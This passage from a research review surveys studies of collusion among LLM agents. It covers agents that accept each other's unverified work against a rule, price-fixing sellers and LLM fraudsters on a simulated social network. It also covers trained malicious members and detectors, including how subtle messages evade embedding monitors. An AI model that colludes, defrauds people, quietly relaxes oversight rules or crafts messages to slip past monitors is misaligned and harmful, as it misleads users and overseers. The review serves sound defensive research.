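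In the meeting task, colluders repeated a false claim that one person would be away all week. In most topologies, belief in the claim rose roughly in line with the number of colluders, while the quality of the schedule suffered less. When each colluder lied about a different person, the schedule got worse but fewer agents believed the lies, especially in full and star networks, where every agent is at most two steps from any other and could check what it had heard.

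All these tests involve a single round of decisions, and the tester knows in advance which agents might collude. Most also use teams running on one model. The tests don't show what happens when agents work together for longer and remember their past interactions.

### Agents that approve each other's work

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied longer interactions in a game where two agents check each other's work. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) describes the game and builds on it. In each episode, both agents decide whether a short program has a bug, exchange messages, and then accept or reject each other's work. A rule allows an agent to accept only on the basis of the other's complete log. Logs run to between 2,000 and 24,000 characters, but messages can hold only 200, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject.

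However, an agent earns 10 points if its verdict matches whether the work was correct, and accepting usually earns the most points. Shi and colleagues counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted. Across ten models, this happened in 94% of the series of episodes they ran. Some pairs openly agreed to accept, while in others one agent privately relaxed the rule.

The 94% figure is striking because nobody had told the agents to break the rule, but it doesn't measure agreement between them. Two agents that separately decide a summary is good enough have broken the same rule without coordinating. Cahyono found an explicit agreement at the start of the collusion in only nine of 45 cases. The agents also couldn't accept anything without breaking the rule. Cahyono calls their first acceptances a reasonable adaptation to it and sees the problem in what they do afterwards.

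### Does collusion outlast its cause?

Cahyono let pairs of agents play until they had twice broken the rule by accepting each other's work. Each pair's history was then saved and resumed several times with one thing changed, so every pair serves as its own baseline. There were 15 histories for each of three models. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted each other's work.

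| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty for each unverified acceptance | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, and a fresh agent replaces one partner | 0% | 0% | 0% |
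| Reward stops, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start collusion, but it wasn't needed to keep it going.

The zeros for replacing one partner are misleading, because the measure counts collusion only when both agents accept unverified work. The newcomer never did, but the old colluder still accepted it in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. If the reward continued, collusion often returned. With Gemini, it returned within five episodes in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new. With GPT-6-Luna, it returned in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both were new. DeepSeek pairs colluded so readily that having an old colluder in the pair made no difference. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer ran on a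 different model.

The agents kept the habit of colluding in their memory, so this is a case of in-context learning. When only the old chat messages were deleted from memory, GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding and Gemini did so in 45% of episodes, while DeepSeek colluded as before. In a small follow-up with GPT-6-Luna, agents that could remember only their last five episodes stopped colluding as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory.

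Cahyono also reports that repairing the channel ends collusion at once. After agents learned that complete logs would fit, they accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. But once an agent has the full log, accepting good work no longer breaks the rule, so the old form of collusion becomes impossible by definition. The test does show that the colluders could still check work properly, but not what they would do if the limit came back.

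The habit seems to have been narrow. In further tests with GPT-6-Luna, colluders never lied to an auditor to protect their partner (0 of 60 answers), and they accepted work that the partner had admitted might be wrong in only 2 of 27 cases. They behaved more as if they had stopped checking the work than as if they were loyal to their partner. Cahyono selected pairs that had colluded fairly quickly, which may overstate how persistent the habit is. In a small test with GPT-6-Luna on database questions, telling the agents that the reward had stopped nearly ended the habit (1 of 25 episodes).

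### Prices in a market

A market has no shared objective from which to calculate regret, so testers compare prices with what economic theory predicts. In Bertrand competition, sellers set their prices at the same time and cheaper sellers attract more customers. The competitive benchmark is the Nash price, at which no seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. The monopoly price is the one that would maximise the sellers' combined profit. A simple index places a price between them:

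index = (price − Nash price) / (monopoly price − Nash price)

If the Nash price is $1.47 and the monopoly price $1.93, a price of $1.70 has an index of 0.5.

A high index can still come from ignorance rather than collusion. When Cahyono tried a market with these two benchmarks, new sellers set their first prices above the monopoly price, near the highest price in their instructions, so replacing a colluder raised prices. Cahyono stopped testing persistence in markets because new agents had no habit of pricing competitively to return to.

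Before there were LLM agents, Calvano and colleagues (2020) showed that pricing programs using Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error, could arrive at prices above the competitive level without communicating. Sceptics replied that such programs need long and costly training and that competitors could easily exploit them. LLM agents avoid the first problem because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told each of two LLM sellers to maximise long-term profit and let them see each other's past prices, but gave them no other way to communicate. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and a 2026 update found the same with GPT-5.2.

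Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices. Agents set higher prices when the instructions repeated that they should focus on long-term profit than when the instructions mentioned that lower prices could increase sales. To test one possible reason, Fish and colleagues rewound a simulation, replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and resumed the simulation. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence than the transcripts alone because it shows that such reasoning can change the price.

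Later work suggests that these high prices are easy to disrupt. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts pricing as collusion only if prices settle at a level above the Nash price. The agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, and "patient" agents were instructed to value future profits.

| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
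| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |

Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference (21%), because the larger one led and the smaller one followed.

How a company deploys an agent can also affect prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. Agents that read the full price history and chose a new price every round kept prices high. Agents that read only a summary and set a mix of prices for the next 25 rounds at once drove prices down when they competed with each other. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions could therefore miss what determines the price.

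In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight sellers each paid a wholesale price of 10 and shared a private channel. They soon agreed on minimum prices, and one seller warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". After Anthropic removed every direct channel, the sellers still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

Anthropic calls both results collusion, but the evidence for the second is weaker. Sellers with the same costs and product should also charge the same price, about 10, when they compete fiercely. Matching prices show collusion only if they are well above that level, and Anthropic doesn't report how high prices went. The result is also hard to reconcile with the 3% that Keppo and colleagues found for five sellers, though the models and markets were different.

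### Is matching prices collusion?

Sellers collude explicitly when they agree on a minimum price in their messages. *Algorithmic collusion* (Dorner, 2021) defines tacit collusion as firms adapting to a joint strategy without communicating. For example, each firm might answer the other's price cuts with a deeper cut. Anthropic's sellers that couldn't message each other could only have colluded tacitly, and researchers disagree about whether high prices alone count as tacit collusion.

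Fish and colleagues define collusion broadly, covering any case in which learning algorithms set prices above the competitive level without humans designing them to. Keppo and colleagues also focus on outcomes, arguing that customers pay the higher price whatever caused it and that nobody can verify how human executives reach their decisions either. Bichler and colleagues report similar outcomes but avoid the word collusion because of its legal meaning.

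Others want evidence of a strategy. The economist Joseph Harrington, as summarised in *Learning to Charge More* (2025), looks for a scheme that rewards high prices and punishes cuts. A tester can check for one by forcing a seller to cut its price and watching whether the others cut theirs for a few rounds and then raise them again. The sellers that Fish and colleagues studied responded to one another's prices in a way that fits this pattern. But *Learning to Charge More* also describes Q-learning sellers that keep prices high without punishing anyone, so a test for punishment can miss some cases.

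Researchers also disagree about how many sellers must take part for pricing to count as collusion. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe a market where one seller sticks to a fixed pattern of high prices and the other learns the most profitable response. Both earn far more than they would under competition, and neither threatens the other. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, objects that collusion requires at least two complicit parties, and that only the first seller is acting uncompetitively, while the second is doing what any good pricing program should. This seems right as a rule for assigning blame, since otherwise a seller could be guilty of collusion just for responding sensibly to the prices it sees. But customers still pay the high prices, and Hartline accepts that regulators would need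 to restrain the first seller anyway.

Whether collusion is illegal depends mostly on whether there was an agreement. US courts have declined to punish tacit collusion alone, partly because it is hard to distinguish from a firm independently taking its rivals into account (*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, 2024). In August 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas casino hotels that used the same pricing software, because their separate decisions to use it did not amount to an agreement (Morrison Foerster, *(Still) All About Algorithms*). Sethi argues in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (2026) that tacit collusion by algorithms should count as a tacit agreement, and that courts could order firms to avoid certain algorithms without setting prices themselves. British law also requires an agreement or a "concerted practice", but the UK's competition authority, the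 CMA, says in *AI and collusion* (2026) that it may be able to remedy coordination through a market investigation without proving either.

The narrow definition of collusion used for teams depends on a goal given to the whole system, so it can't settle whether sellers who keep prices high are colluding. Each seller's assigned goal is its own profit, which high prices serve. A tester can still report separately how far prices are above the competitive level, what the agents wrote to each other, and how they respond when one of them is forced to cut its price. A regulator might act on the prices alone, while a prosecutor would probably need the messages.

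## How much harm a few malicious agents can do

Researchers test for collusion to learn whether agents will turn against their group. To measure how much damage disloyal agents can do, they give a few members harmful instructions or harmful training and record how much worse the group does. The fairest comparison is with a group of the same size in which honest agents replace the malicious ones, but not every study makes this comparison.

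### Fraud on a simulated social network

In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a simulated social network with 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters, all of them LLM agents. Everyone could post, comment and send private messages, and the ordinary users could transfer money. The fraudsters' posts covered 28 kinds of scam, such as fake investments and bogus charities. The fraudsters were instructed to get as many users as possible to send money, but could decide how to do it and whether to help one another.

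Each fraud began with a public post that caught a user's attention, moved to a private conversation that built trust, and ended with a request for payment. Fraudsters could message one another and read a shared record of what had worked. In one case, a fraudster asked an accomplice to support its post about dating coaching, and the accomplice commented that the programme had saved its relationships.

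Ren and colleagues used two measures:

conversation rate = private conversations ending in fraud / all private conversations between fraudsters and users

population rate = users defrauded / all users

| Fraudsters' model | Conversation rate | Population rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.2% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.0% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 11.1% | 4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0% | 2% |

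(The paper does not explain how Qwen defrauded two users without one successful conversation.)

Claude was at least as persuasive in private as DeepSeek-R1, but R1's agents reached far more people. They wrote 1,548 comments, while GPT-4o's wrote 193, and these comments kept the R1 agents' posts near the top of users' feeds. R1's fraudsters privately contacted 75 of the 100 users, and 41 users heard from at least two of them. DeepSeek-V3's fraudsters contacted 16 users, 6 of whom heard from at least two. Hardly any of the models refused to take part. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused in 0.3% of cases, and only Llama-3.1-405B often chose to do nothing.

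To measure what cooperation added, Ren and colleagues stopped R1's fraudsters from sharing information privately. The population rate fell from 41% to 17%, and the conversation rate fell from 60% to 35%. The paper gives no margin of error, but its results for ten DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters among 100 users range from 11% to 18% across experiments. The 24-point fall in the population rate is much larger than that seven-point spread, though a difference of five points would mean little.

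Fraud succeeded more often in longer conversations. R1 succeeded in 11% of conversations within 5 rounds and 60% within 40, although some of this rise must come from having more chances to ask. The model the victims ran on mattered at least as much. DeepSeek-V3 defrauded 11% of users running on Qwen-2.5-32B, 4% of those on the larger Qwen-2.5-72B, and 1% of those on DeepSeek-V3 itself.

Ren and colleagues also conclude that a lower share of fraudsters reduces harm. Ten fraudsters defrauded 12 of 100 users (12%), 15 of 200 (7.5%) and 7 of 500 (1.4%). The share of users defrauded fell with each increase in population, but the number of victims fell only in the largest one. When the numbers of fraudsters and users both grew tenfold, the share of users defrauded hardly changed, from 18% to 16.5%.

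The table shows what three countermeasures achieved against DeepSeek-V3.

| Countermeasure | Conversation rate | Population rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 15% |
| Warning labels on posts and in private chats | 50.0% | 10% |
| A monitor that bans suspicious accounts | 6.7% | 3% |
| All users encouraged to spread warnings | 12.5% | 2% |

Ren and colleagues interpret the rise from 45.8% to 50.0% as a sign that the fraudsters adapted to the labels. But their counts of private contacts imply only about 24 conversations, so the rise could be due to one extra success. Spreading warnings worked nearly as well when only half the users took part.

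### One malicious model among six

A malicious member's influence also depends on how the group combines its members' work. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Among Us*, added one malicious model to five honest ones, all versions of the small model Qwen2.5-7B. They made models malicious in four ways:

- instructions to give wrong or harmful answers
- steering, which adds a pattern to the model's internal numbers while it runs
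- training on examples of bad answers
- reinforcement learning with the rewards reversed, so that worse answers earned more

They tested these models in four kinds of collaboration system, with two versions of each. The losses below are averages across ten tests, for the most damaging kind of malicious model.

| System | How it combines the models | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Picks one model to answer each question | 22% and 35% |
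| Discussion | Lets models read one another's answers or feedback | 5% and 7% |
| Joint word choice | Combines the models' scores for each next word | None with simple averaging |
| Merging | Combines the models' weights into one model | None and 8% |

Across all systems and kinds of malicious model, performance fell by 7.12% on reasoning and 7.94% on safety. Routing did worst because a malicious model that gets picked writes the whole answer, whereas in simple averaging each model has only a small influence on each word. With one router, the score on school maths problems fell from 73.8% to 26.0%. If the honest models stayed as accurate as before, the router must have sent at least 65% of the questions (1 − 26.0/73.8) to the malicious model, even though it was one of six.

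Malicious instructions did relatively little harm. They lowered the performance of routers and discussions by 3 to 4% on average, while training with reversed rewards lowered that of routers by 12%. Many other studies create malicious agents by instruction alone, so they may understate the harm a deliberately trained agent could do.

The comparison is flawed because the honest group had five models and the infiltrated group had six. A group of six honest models would have been a better baseline. Some scores rose after the malicious model joined. In debates, for example, the maths score rose from 65.3% to 72.6% when the model trained on reversed rewards was added.

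More malicious models did more harm. Five of them cut performance by 88% on a safety test, 59% on maths and 52% on a test of truthfulness. Malicious models that all misbehaved in the same way did more damage than models that misbehaved in different ways.

As a remedy, Yang, Ding and colleagues had an outside model score each member's first answer and exclude the worst. They also tried methods without a supervisor, such as having the members vote on whom to exclude. On average, these remedies brought performance back to 95.31% of its original level. This percentage is higher than the share of the loss that was recovered. On one safety test, for example, a router's score fell from 0.568 to 0.368 and recovered to 0.541, which is 95% of the original score but 87% of the loss. Discussions lost at most 7% on average, so without any remedy they would have kept about 93% or more of their original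 performance. Safety was the hardest to restore, and in the worst case it reached only about 75% of its original level.

### An insider who blocks agreement

A malicious member can also do harm by keeping the others from deciding anything. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, placed three honest agents running on GPT-4o at random positions on a line from 0 to 20. The agents had ten rounds of messages and moves to meet at one position. A fourth member, the insider, secretly tried to prevent this. In the baseline, another honest agent took the insider's place.

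The honest agents agreed in 95% of runs without an insider, in 86% when the insider had only malicious instructions, and in 83% when it had been trained for the task. With 500 runs per condition, the 9-point drop with the instructed insider is clearly real (95% confidence interval about 5 to 13 points). The further 3-point drop with the trained insider could be chance (−2 to 7), so the paper's claim that training makes the attack more effective needs more evidence.

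The results also varied with the honest agents' personalities, which Sun and colleagues set through instructions. In groups with two stubborn agents and one suggestible agent, the trained insider cut agreement from 96% to 70%. In groups with two stubborn agents and one neutral agent, agreement rose from 82% to 96% with the insider present. Each mix had only 50 runs, so some of this variation is probably noise. The task had no right answer, so it measures how well an insider can obstruct a group but not how well an insider can lead a group to a bad decision.

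### Six threats and one score

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks by malicious members with attacks from outside the group. Its benchmark contains 300 attacks on groups of four agents working in education, law, finance, healthcare or news. The study tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several small open models. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the ten models, for three ways of organising a group in the software framework AutoGen.

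| Threat | Orchestrator | Fixed turns | Agents choose who goes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction in the user's request | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| Request that falsely claims authority | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Harmful instruction in a tool's output | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| One agent that gives false or useless output | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Two agents that collude | 4% | 13% | 3% |
| Two agents that contradict each other | 10% | 23% | 14% |

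Only the last three threats involve malicious members. Collusion looks almost harmless because an attack counted as successful only if both colluders completed their part. With GPT-4o and fixed turns, both did so in 6% of cases, while at least one did in 48%. The 48% figure is more relevant if either agent's part is harmful by itself.

Kavathekar and colleagues also wanted a measure that would not reward a system for refusing everything. For each threat, they sorted the outcomes into four groups and calculated

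safety = A₁ + 0.5A₂ − 0.5A₃ − A₄

Here A₁ is the percentage of attacks that the system refused at once, and A₂ the percentage it refused after starting. A₃ is the percentage it tried to carry out but failed, and A₄ the percentage that succeeded. They rescaled this to run from 0 to 100 and averaged it over the six threats to get S. They then combined S with P, the percentage of necessary tools that the system used correctly on harmless tasks, in an Effective Robustness Score:

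ERS = 2SP / (S + P)

The ERS is the harmonic mean of S and P, so it is low if either is low. GPT-4o with an orchestrator had S = 36.5 and P = 79, so its ERS was 50. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite with fixed turns was safer, with S = 54.5, but its P was only 17, so its ERS was 26.

An attack that fails without a refusal still lowers the safety score, so a group can lose points for colluders who were not competent enough to do any harm. It is also unclear how the score was rescaled. Mapping the range from −100 to 100 directly onto 0 to 100 would give GPT-4 with an orchestrator about 16, but its published safety score is 35. If the scale depends on which systems were in the comparison, nobody can compare these scores with results from another study.

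### Why honest members fail to correct the harm

In most of these groups, honest agents outnumbered malicious ones and could have overruled or ignored them. Two experiments by Anthropic suggest why honest agents often don't.

One experiment tested whether an agent notices a liar. A listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. It relied on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted the honest scouts' reports. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

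The other experiment had no liar. Four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members showed which was right. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so 17 to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was right in nearly every case, so the agents could understand the evidence but failed to share it or to act on it.

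Psychologists call this a hidden-profile task, and people find it hard too. A 2012 meta-analysis, which *Consilience* (2026) summarises, found that human groups spend much more time on facts everyone knows than on facts only one member knows. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) uses the same comparison with a fully informed single agent to separate failures of interaction from weak reasoning.

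It might seem that agents should simply be more suspicious. Suppose an agent believes a claim that no other member confirms with probability a. If the claim is a lie, the agent decides correctly with probability 1 − a. If it is the missing fact in a hidden-profile task, the agent decides correctly with probability a. When both cases are equally common, its overall accuracy is

½(1 − a) + ½a = ½

whatever the value of a. More suspicion protects the agent from the liar and makes it ignore the one colleague who knows better.

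Agents can do better if their trust depends on the situation. In the scout experiment, other sources contradicted the lies, whereas in the hidden-profile task nobody could confirm or contradict the decisive facts. An agent that treats contradicted and unconfirmed claims differently could therefore succeed at both, and Mythos 5 did fairly well at both. But a malicious member could still deceive such an agent by lying only about things that nobody else can check. Anthropic points out that people deal with this problem through institutions such as reputation, courts and peer review, which agents do not yet have.

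### When no agent is malicious

A group of agents can do serious harm even when none of them is malicious, if the person directing them divides the work cleverly. The hackers behind the GTG-1002 espionage campaign did this with Claude. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), they targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. Claude's unreliability limited the damage somewhat, because it sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented data, and the hackers had to check its results.

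Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that this way of working has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Counting malicious agents in such a case would be misleading. We also learn little about it from the experiments with planted members, because there is no bad member for the others to outvote.

### Comparing the studies

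| Study | Malicious members | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 10 of 110 (9%) | Defrauded up to 41% of users |
| Yang, Ding and colleagues | 1 of 6 (17%) | Cut average performance by 0 to 35% |
| Sun and colleagues | 1 of 4 (25%) | Cut agreement from 95% to 83–86% |
| Kavathekar and colleagues, one false agent | 1 of 4 (25%) | Succeeded in 44 to 47% of attacks |

The effects are too different to rank, but the share of malicious members is a poor guide to the harm they do. Where that share was smallest, fraudsters defrauded two-fifths of the population, because each could approach many users and needed no one else's approval. The insiders in the consensus study made up a quarter of their groups but usually failed.

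Within a single study, the share of malicious agents matters more. In *TodyComm* (2026), groups of six agents answered 91% of school maths problems correctly with no malicious members, 71% with two and 50% with four. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) kept the share at 20% and found that attacks became slightly less successful as groups grew from 5 to 20 agents. Using several different models also made groups safer, but when Yang, Ding and colleagues used five different honest models, a malicious one still lowered the maths score in five of eight tests.

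How agents are connected affects how far harm spreads and how easy it is to undo. In *TAMAS*, harmful instructions in a tool's output succeeded half as often when an orchestrator coordinated the agents as when the agents took fixed turns, but a compromised orchestrator could endanger the whole group. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) adds that shared memory makes recovery much harder.

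Even small differences in software can change the result. Llama-3.1-8B had an ERS of 22 when its agents took turns in the AutoGen framework and 81 when they worked in sequence in the CrewAI framework, largely because it refused more often in CrewAI. So a company can't assume that a model's published score applies to its own system.

Model strength is the hardest factor to extrapolate from these experiments to real networks. Most of the experiments used models that are now well behind the best, and newer models will make both better attackers and better defenders. In the fraud study, DeepSeek-V3 defrauded only 1% of users that ran on the same model, so the 41% figure partly reflects a strong attacker facing weak victims. Real networks will contain such mismatches, since some people will keep using old or cheap agents. They will also contain human users, and none of these experiments tested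 how easily the fraudulent agents could deceive a person.

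## Detecting malicious agents from messages and interaction patterns

Honest agents often fail to notice a malicious one, so an operator may want a separate detector. The easiest kind to deploy uses only the agents' messages and actions, so it works even when a model's developer gives no access to the model's internal states.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector usually gives each episode (one run of a group on one task) a score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Four numbers describe how well it does:

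- recall: the share of malicious episodes that raise an alarm
- false-alarm rate: the share of honest episodes that raise an alarm
- precision: the share of alarms that are right
- AUROC: the chance that a random malicious episode scores higher than a random honest one

Suppose a company runs 10,000 episodes, of which 50 are malicious, and its detector has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The detector catches 45 of the 50 malicious episodes. It also flags about 100 of the 9,950 honest ones, so fewer than a third of its alarms are right. In general, if π is the share of malicious episodes, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate,

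precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Catching all 50 malicious episodes would raise precision only from 31% to 33%. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 82%.

Precision also depends heavily on π. If half of the episodes were malicious, the same detector would have a precision of 99%. Attackers are common in most laboratory tests, so precision measured in these tests is a poor guide to precision in ordinary use.

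AUROC doesn't depend on π, but it summarizes performance across all thresholds, including those that would flag a large share of honest episodes. Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore perform very differently at a threshold that flags few enough honest episodes for a company to use.

### Language models that read the transcript

A second language model can read the transcript and judge whether agents are colluding. Nakamura and colleagues rated messages this way. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested whether such judges can flag collusion before the harm happens.

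Committees of three to eight agents discussed a case, such as a hiring decision, for four rounds and then voted between two options. The evidence supported one of them. In 1,000 episodes, some agents had secret instructions to steer the committee towards the other option, the target. If there were two or more such agents, they also shared a private channel. In another 1,900 episodes, nobody colluded. The judges were two small open models, Qwen3-14B and Mistral-Small-24B, and the detector worked as follows:

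1. Give the judge the public conversation so far.
2. For each agent, ask whether it is secretly coordinating with others, and use the probability of a "Yes" as its score.
3. Combine the agents' scores into one score for the group, for example by taking the highest.
4. Raise an alarm if this score exceeds a threshold that 1% of honest episodes exceed.

Both judges had an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Qwen caught 10% of the attempts and Mistral caught 25%, although their AUROCs were the same. In the company's 10,000 episodes, Mistral would catch about 12 of the 50 malicious ones and raise 100 false alarms.

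The high scores after the vote are misleading. Collusion counted as successful when every colluder voted for the target, so a judge could detect successful collusion just by reading the result. A rule that flagged any episode in which someone voted for the target had an AUROC of 0.99. A real monitor couldn't apply this rule, because the colluders' target would be unknown.

Monitors often have little evidence to read before the vote, because in 57% of the attempts no colluder argued for the target in public. Mohsin and Rahman also built a detector that had access to every agent's public position in every round, and it caught only 5% of attempts. They treat this as an upper limit for monitors that read the conversation, but Mistral caught 25%, so it must have used something besides the agents' positions, perhaps their tone or phrasing.

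A stronger judge would probably catch more, and giving the judge more to read also helps. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that monitors of single agents usually did better when they could read the agent's written reasoning, since a list of low-level actions reveals little about their purpose. In rare cases, the reasoning led the monitor to excuse a harmful action.

A judge may also need to read several transcripts together. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a harmful cybersecurity task split among agents in different user accounts. Each transcript looked harmless on its own, and the attack could take more than twice as many actions as it could without splitting before a standard monitor detected it. Catching it earlier requires a monitor that tracks activity across accounts.

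A judge that rereads the whole conversation after every round is expensive to run, especially in long discussions. It reads 10 rounds' worth of text in a four-round discussion and 5,050 rounds' worth in a 100-round discussion. An operator on a budget can run the judge less often, but alarms will then come later.

### Comparing messages as vectors

A method that needs less compute uses a small model, called an encoder, to turn each message into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, or vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The detector then looks for messages whose vectors are far from the usual ones.

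Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, combine embeddings with information about who sends messages to whom:

1. After each round, an encoder turns each agent's messages so far into a vector hᵢ, and the messages from agent j to agent i into a vector eᵢⱼ.
2. A graph neural network, a model that learns from networks, updates each agent's vector using the vectors of the agents that send it messages.
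3. The network repeats this update, which brings in information from agents further away.
4. A classifier turns each agent's final vector into a probability that an attack has compromised the agent.

One update has the form

new hᵢ = combine(hᵢ, aggregate of ψ(hⱼ, eᵢⱼ))

Here ψ combines a sender's vector with the vector of its messages, and the aggregate covers every agent j that sends messages to i. The same statement can therefore look more suspicious if it follows a suspicious message from another agent.

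The detector needs training examples in which somebody has labelled the attackers. Wang and colleagues generated these with groups running on GPT-4o-mini. If p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for an attacked agent and 0 otherwise, training reduces the average of

−[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

This penalty is 0.1 for giving a real attacker a probability of 90%, and 2.3 for giving it 10%.

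In the experiments, G-Safeguard cut flagged agents off from the others. In star networks of DeepSeek-V3 agents answering common-sense questions, 25% of agents gave wrong or malicious answers at the start. After three rounds, the share was 74% without G-Safeguard and 29% with it. A detector trained on groups of eight agents also reduced the share from 51% to 12% in a group of 65.

G-Safeguard did worse when the attack came through a tool and the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In all four topologies, more agents misbehaved with G-Safeguard than without it. Wang and colleagues point out that it can't prevent the first infection, because it has to detect bad messages before it can react.

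Labelled attacks are hard to obtain outside the laboratory. *BlindGuard* (2025) describes a graph detector that trains without them.

### When malicious messages resemble honest ones

Embedding methods depend on malicious messages looking different from honest ones. In *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) prove that a detector must accept some messages close to honest ones.

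Suppose the detector gives each vector a score and accepts a message if its score is at least 0. Every honest message scores at least γ, and the score changes by at most L per unit of distance. A malicious message at distance d from an honest one then has

score ≥ γ − L · d

so the detector accepts it whenever d ≤ γ/L. With γ = 2 and L = 4, for example, it accepts everything within 0.5 of an honest message.

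The proof doesn't show how large this region is in practice. It must end before the nearest malicious message that the detector rejects, since that message scores below 0. If developers train a detector only on obvious attacks, which lie far from honest messages, the region can be very wide. Training on subtler attacks should shrink it.

The proof also doesn't show that messages inside the region can do harm, so Zhang and colleagues tested three subtle attacks. The attackers' messages either stayed close to honest ones or provoked disagreement that made honest messages less alike. In one attack, the attackers' messages were on average 0.156 from honest agents' messages, while messages from honest agents who disagreed with each other were 0.162 apart, so a detector that removes outliers could remove honest dissenters as readily as attackers.

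The table shows how accurately groups running on Llama-3.1-8B answered general-knowledge questions. GUARDIAN is another graph detector that uses embeddings.

| Defence | No attack | Obvious attack | Subtle attacks, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 21% | 39% |
| G-Safeguard | 68% | 42% | 39% |
| GUARDIAN | 67% | 34% | 33% |
| Confidence filter | 68% | 62% | 53% |

G-Safeguard doubled accuracy under the obvious attack but made no difference under the subtle ones. However, when groups running on Qwen3-4B solved school maths problems under the subtle attacks, it raised accuracy from 81% to 89%.

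The confidence filter is Zhang and colleagues' own proposal. It measures how unsure a model was when it chose each word, or more exactly each token (a word or part of a word). If the model gave the possible tokens probabilities p, its uncertainty is the entropy

H = −Σ p · log p

This uncertainty score is 0 when the model assigns all probability to one token and 0.69 when it splits the probability equally between two. The filter averages the scores of the most uncertain tokens in a message and withholds or downgrades the message if the average is too high. It needs token probabilities, which some companies provide even when they keep the rest of the model closed.

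The filter can silence an honest agent that is rightly unsure. The attackers in these tests were ordinary models instructed to argue for wrong answers, which may have made them hesitant. Models trained to give wrong answers might do so confidently and pass the filter.

Both signals weaken as honest agents repeat what attackers have told them. Under the subtle attacks, the embedding signal's score for separating attackers from honest agents (apparently AUROC) fell from 0.60 in the first round to 0.50 in the third, and the confidence signal's score fell from 0.83 to 0.55. When the filter removed suspicious messages from the start, the confidence signal still scored 0.75 in the third round.

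The signals also faded faster in dense networks. Attackers steered the final decision in 48% of cases when every agent was connected to every other, compared with 18% in a chain. A detector that runs only at the end of a long discussion may therefore fail to distinguish attackers from other agents, because their messages have become too similar.

### Watching who supports whom

A detector can also examine how agents treat one another. Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *GroupGuard*, look for three patterns that suggest a coalition:

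- false consensus: members keep endorsing one another and press those who disagree
- targeted suppression: members concentrate on discrediting one agent
- group exclusion: members reject whatever any outsider proposes

A language model labels each message as support, questioning or information. GroupGuard adds these up over several rounds to measure how strongly each agent supports or questions each of the others. Then it finds clusters of agents that support one another and calculates three quantities for each cluster:

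loyalty = total support among members / number of ordered pairs of members

aggression = total questioning of outsiders / number of member–outsider pairs

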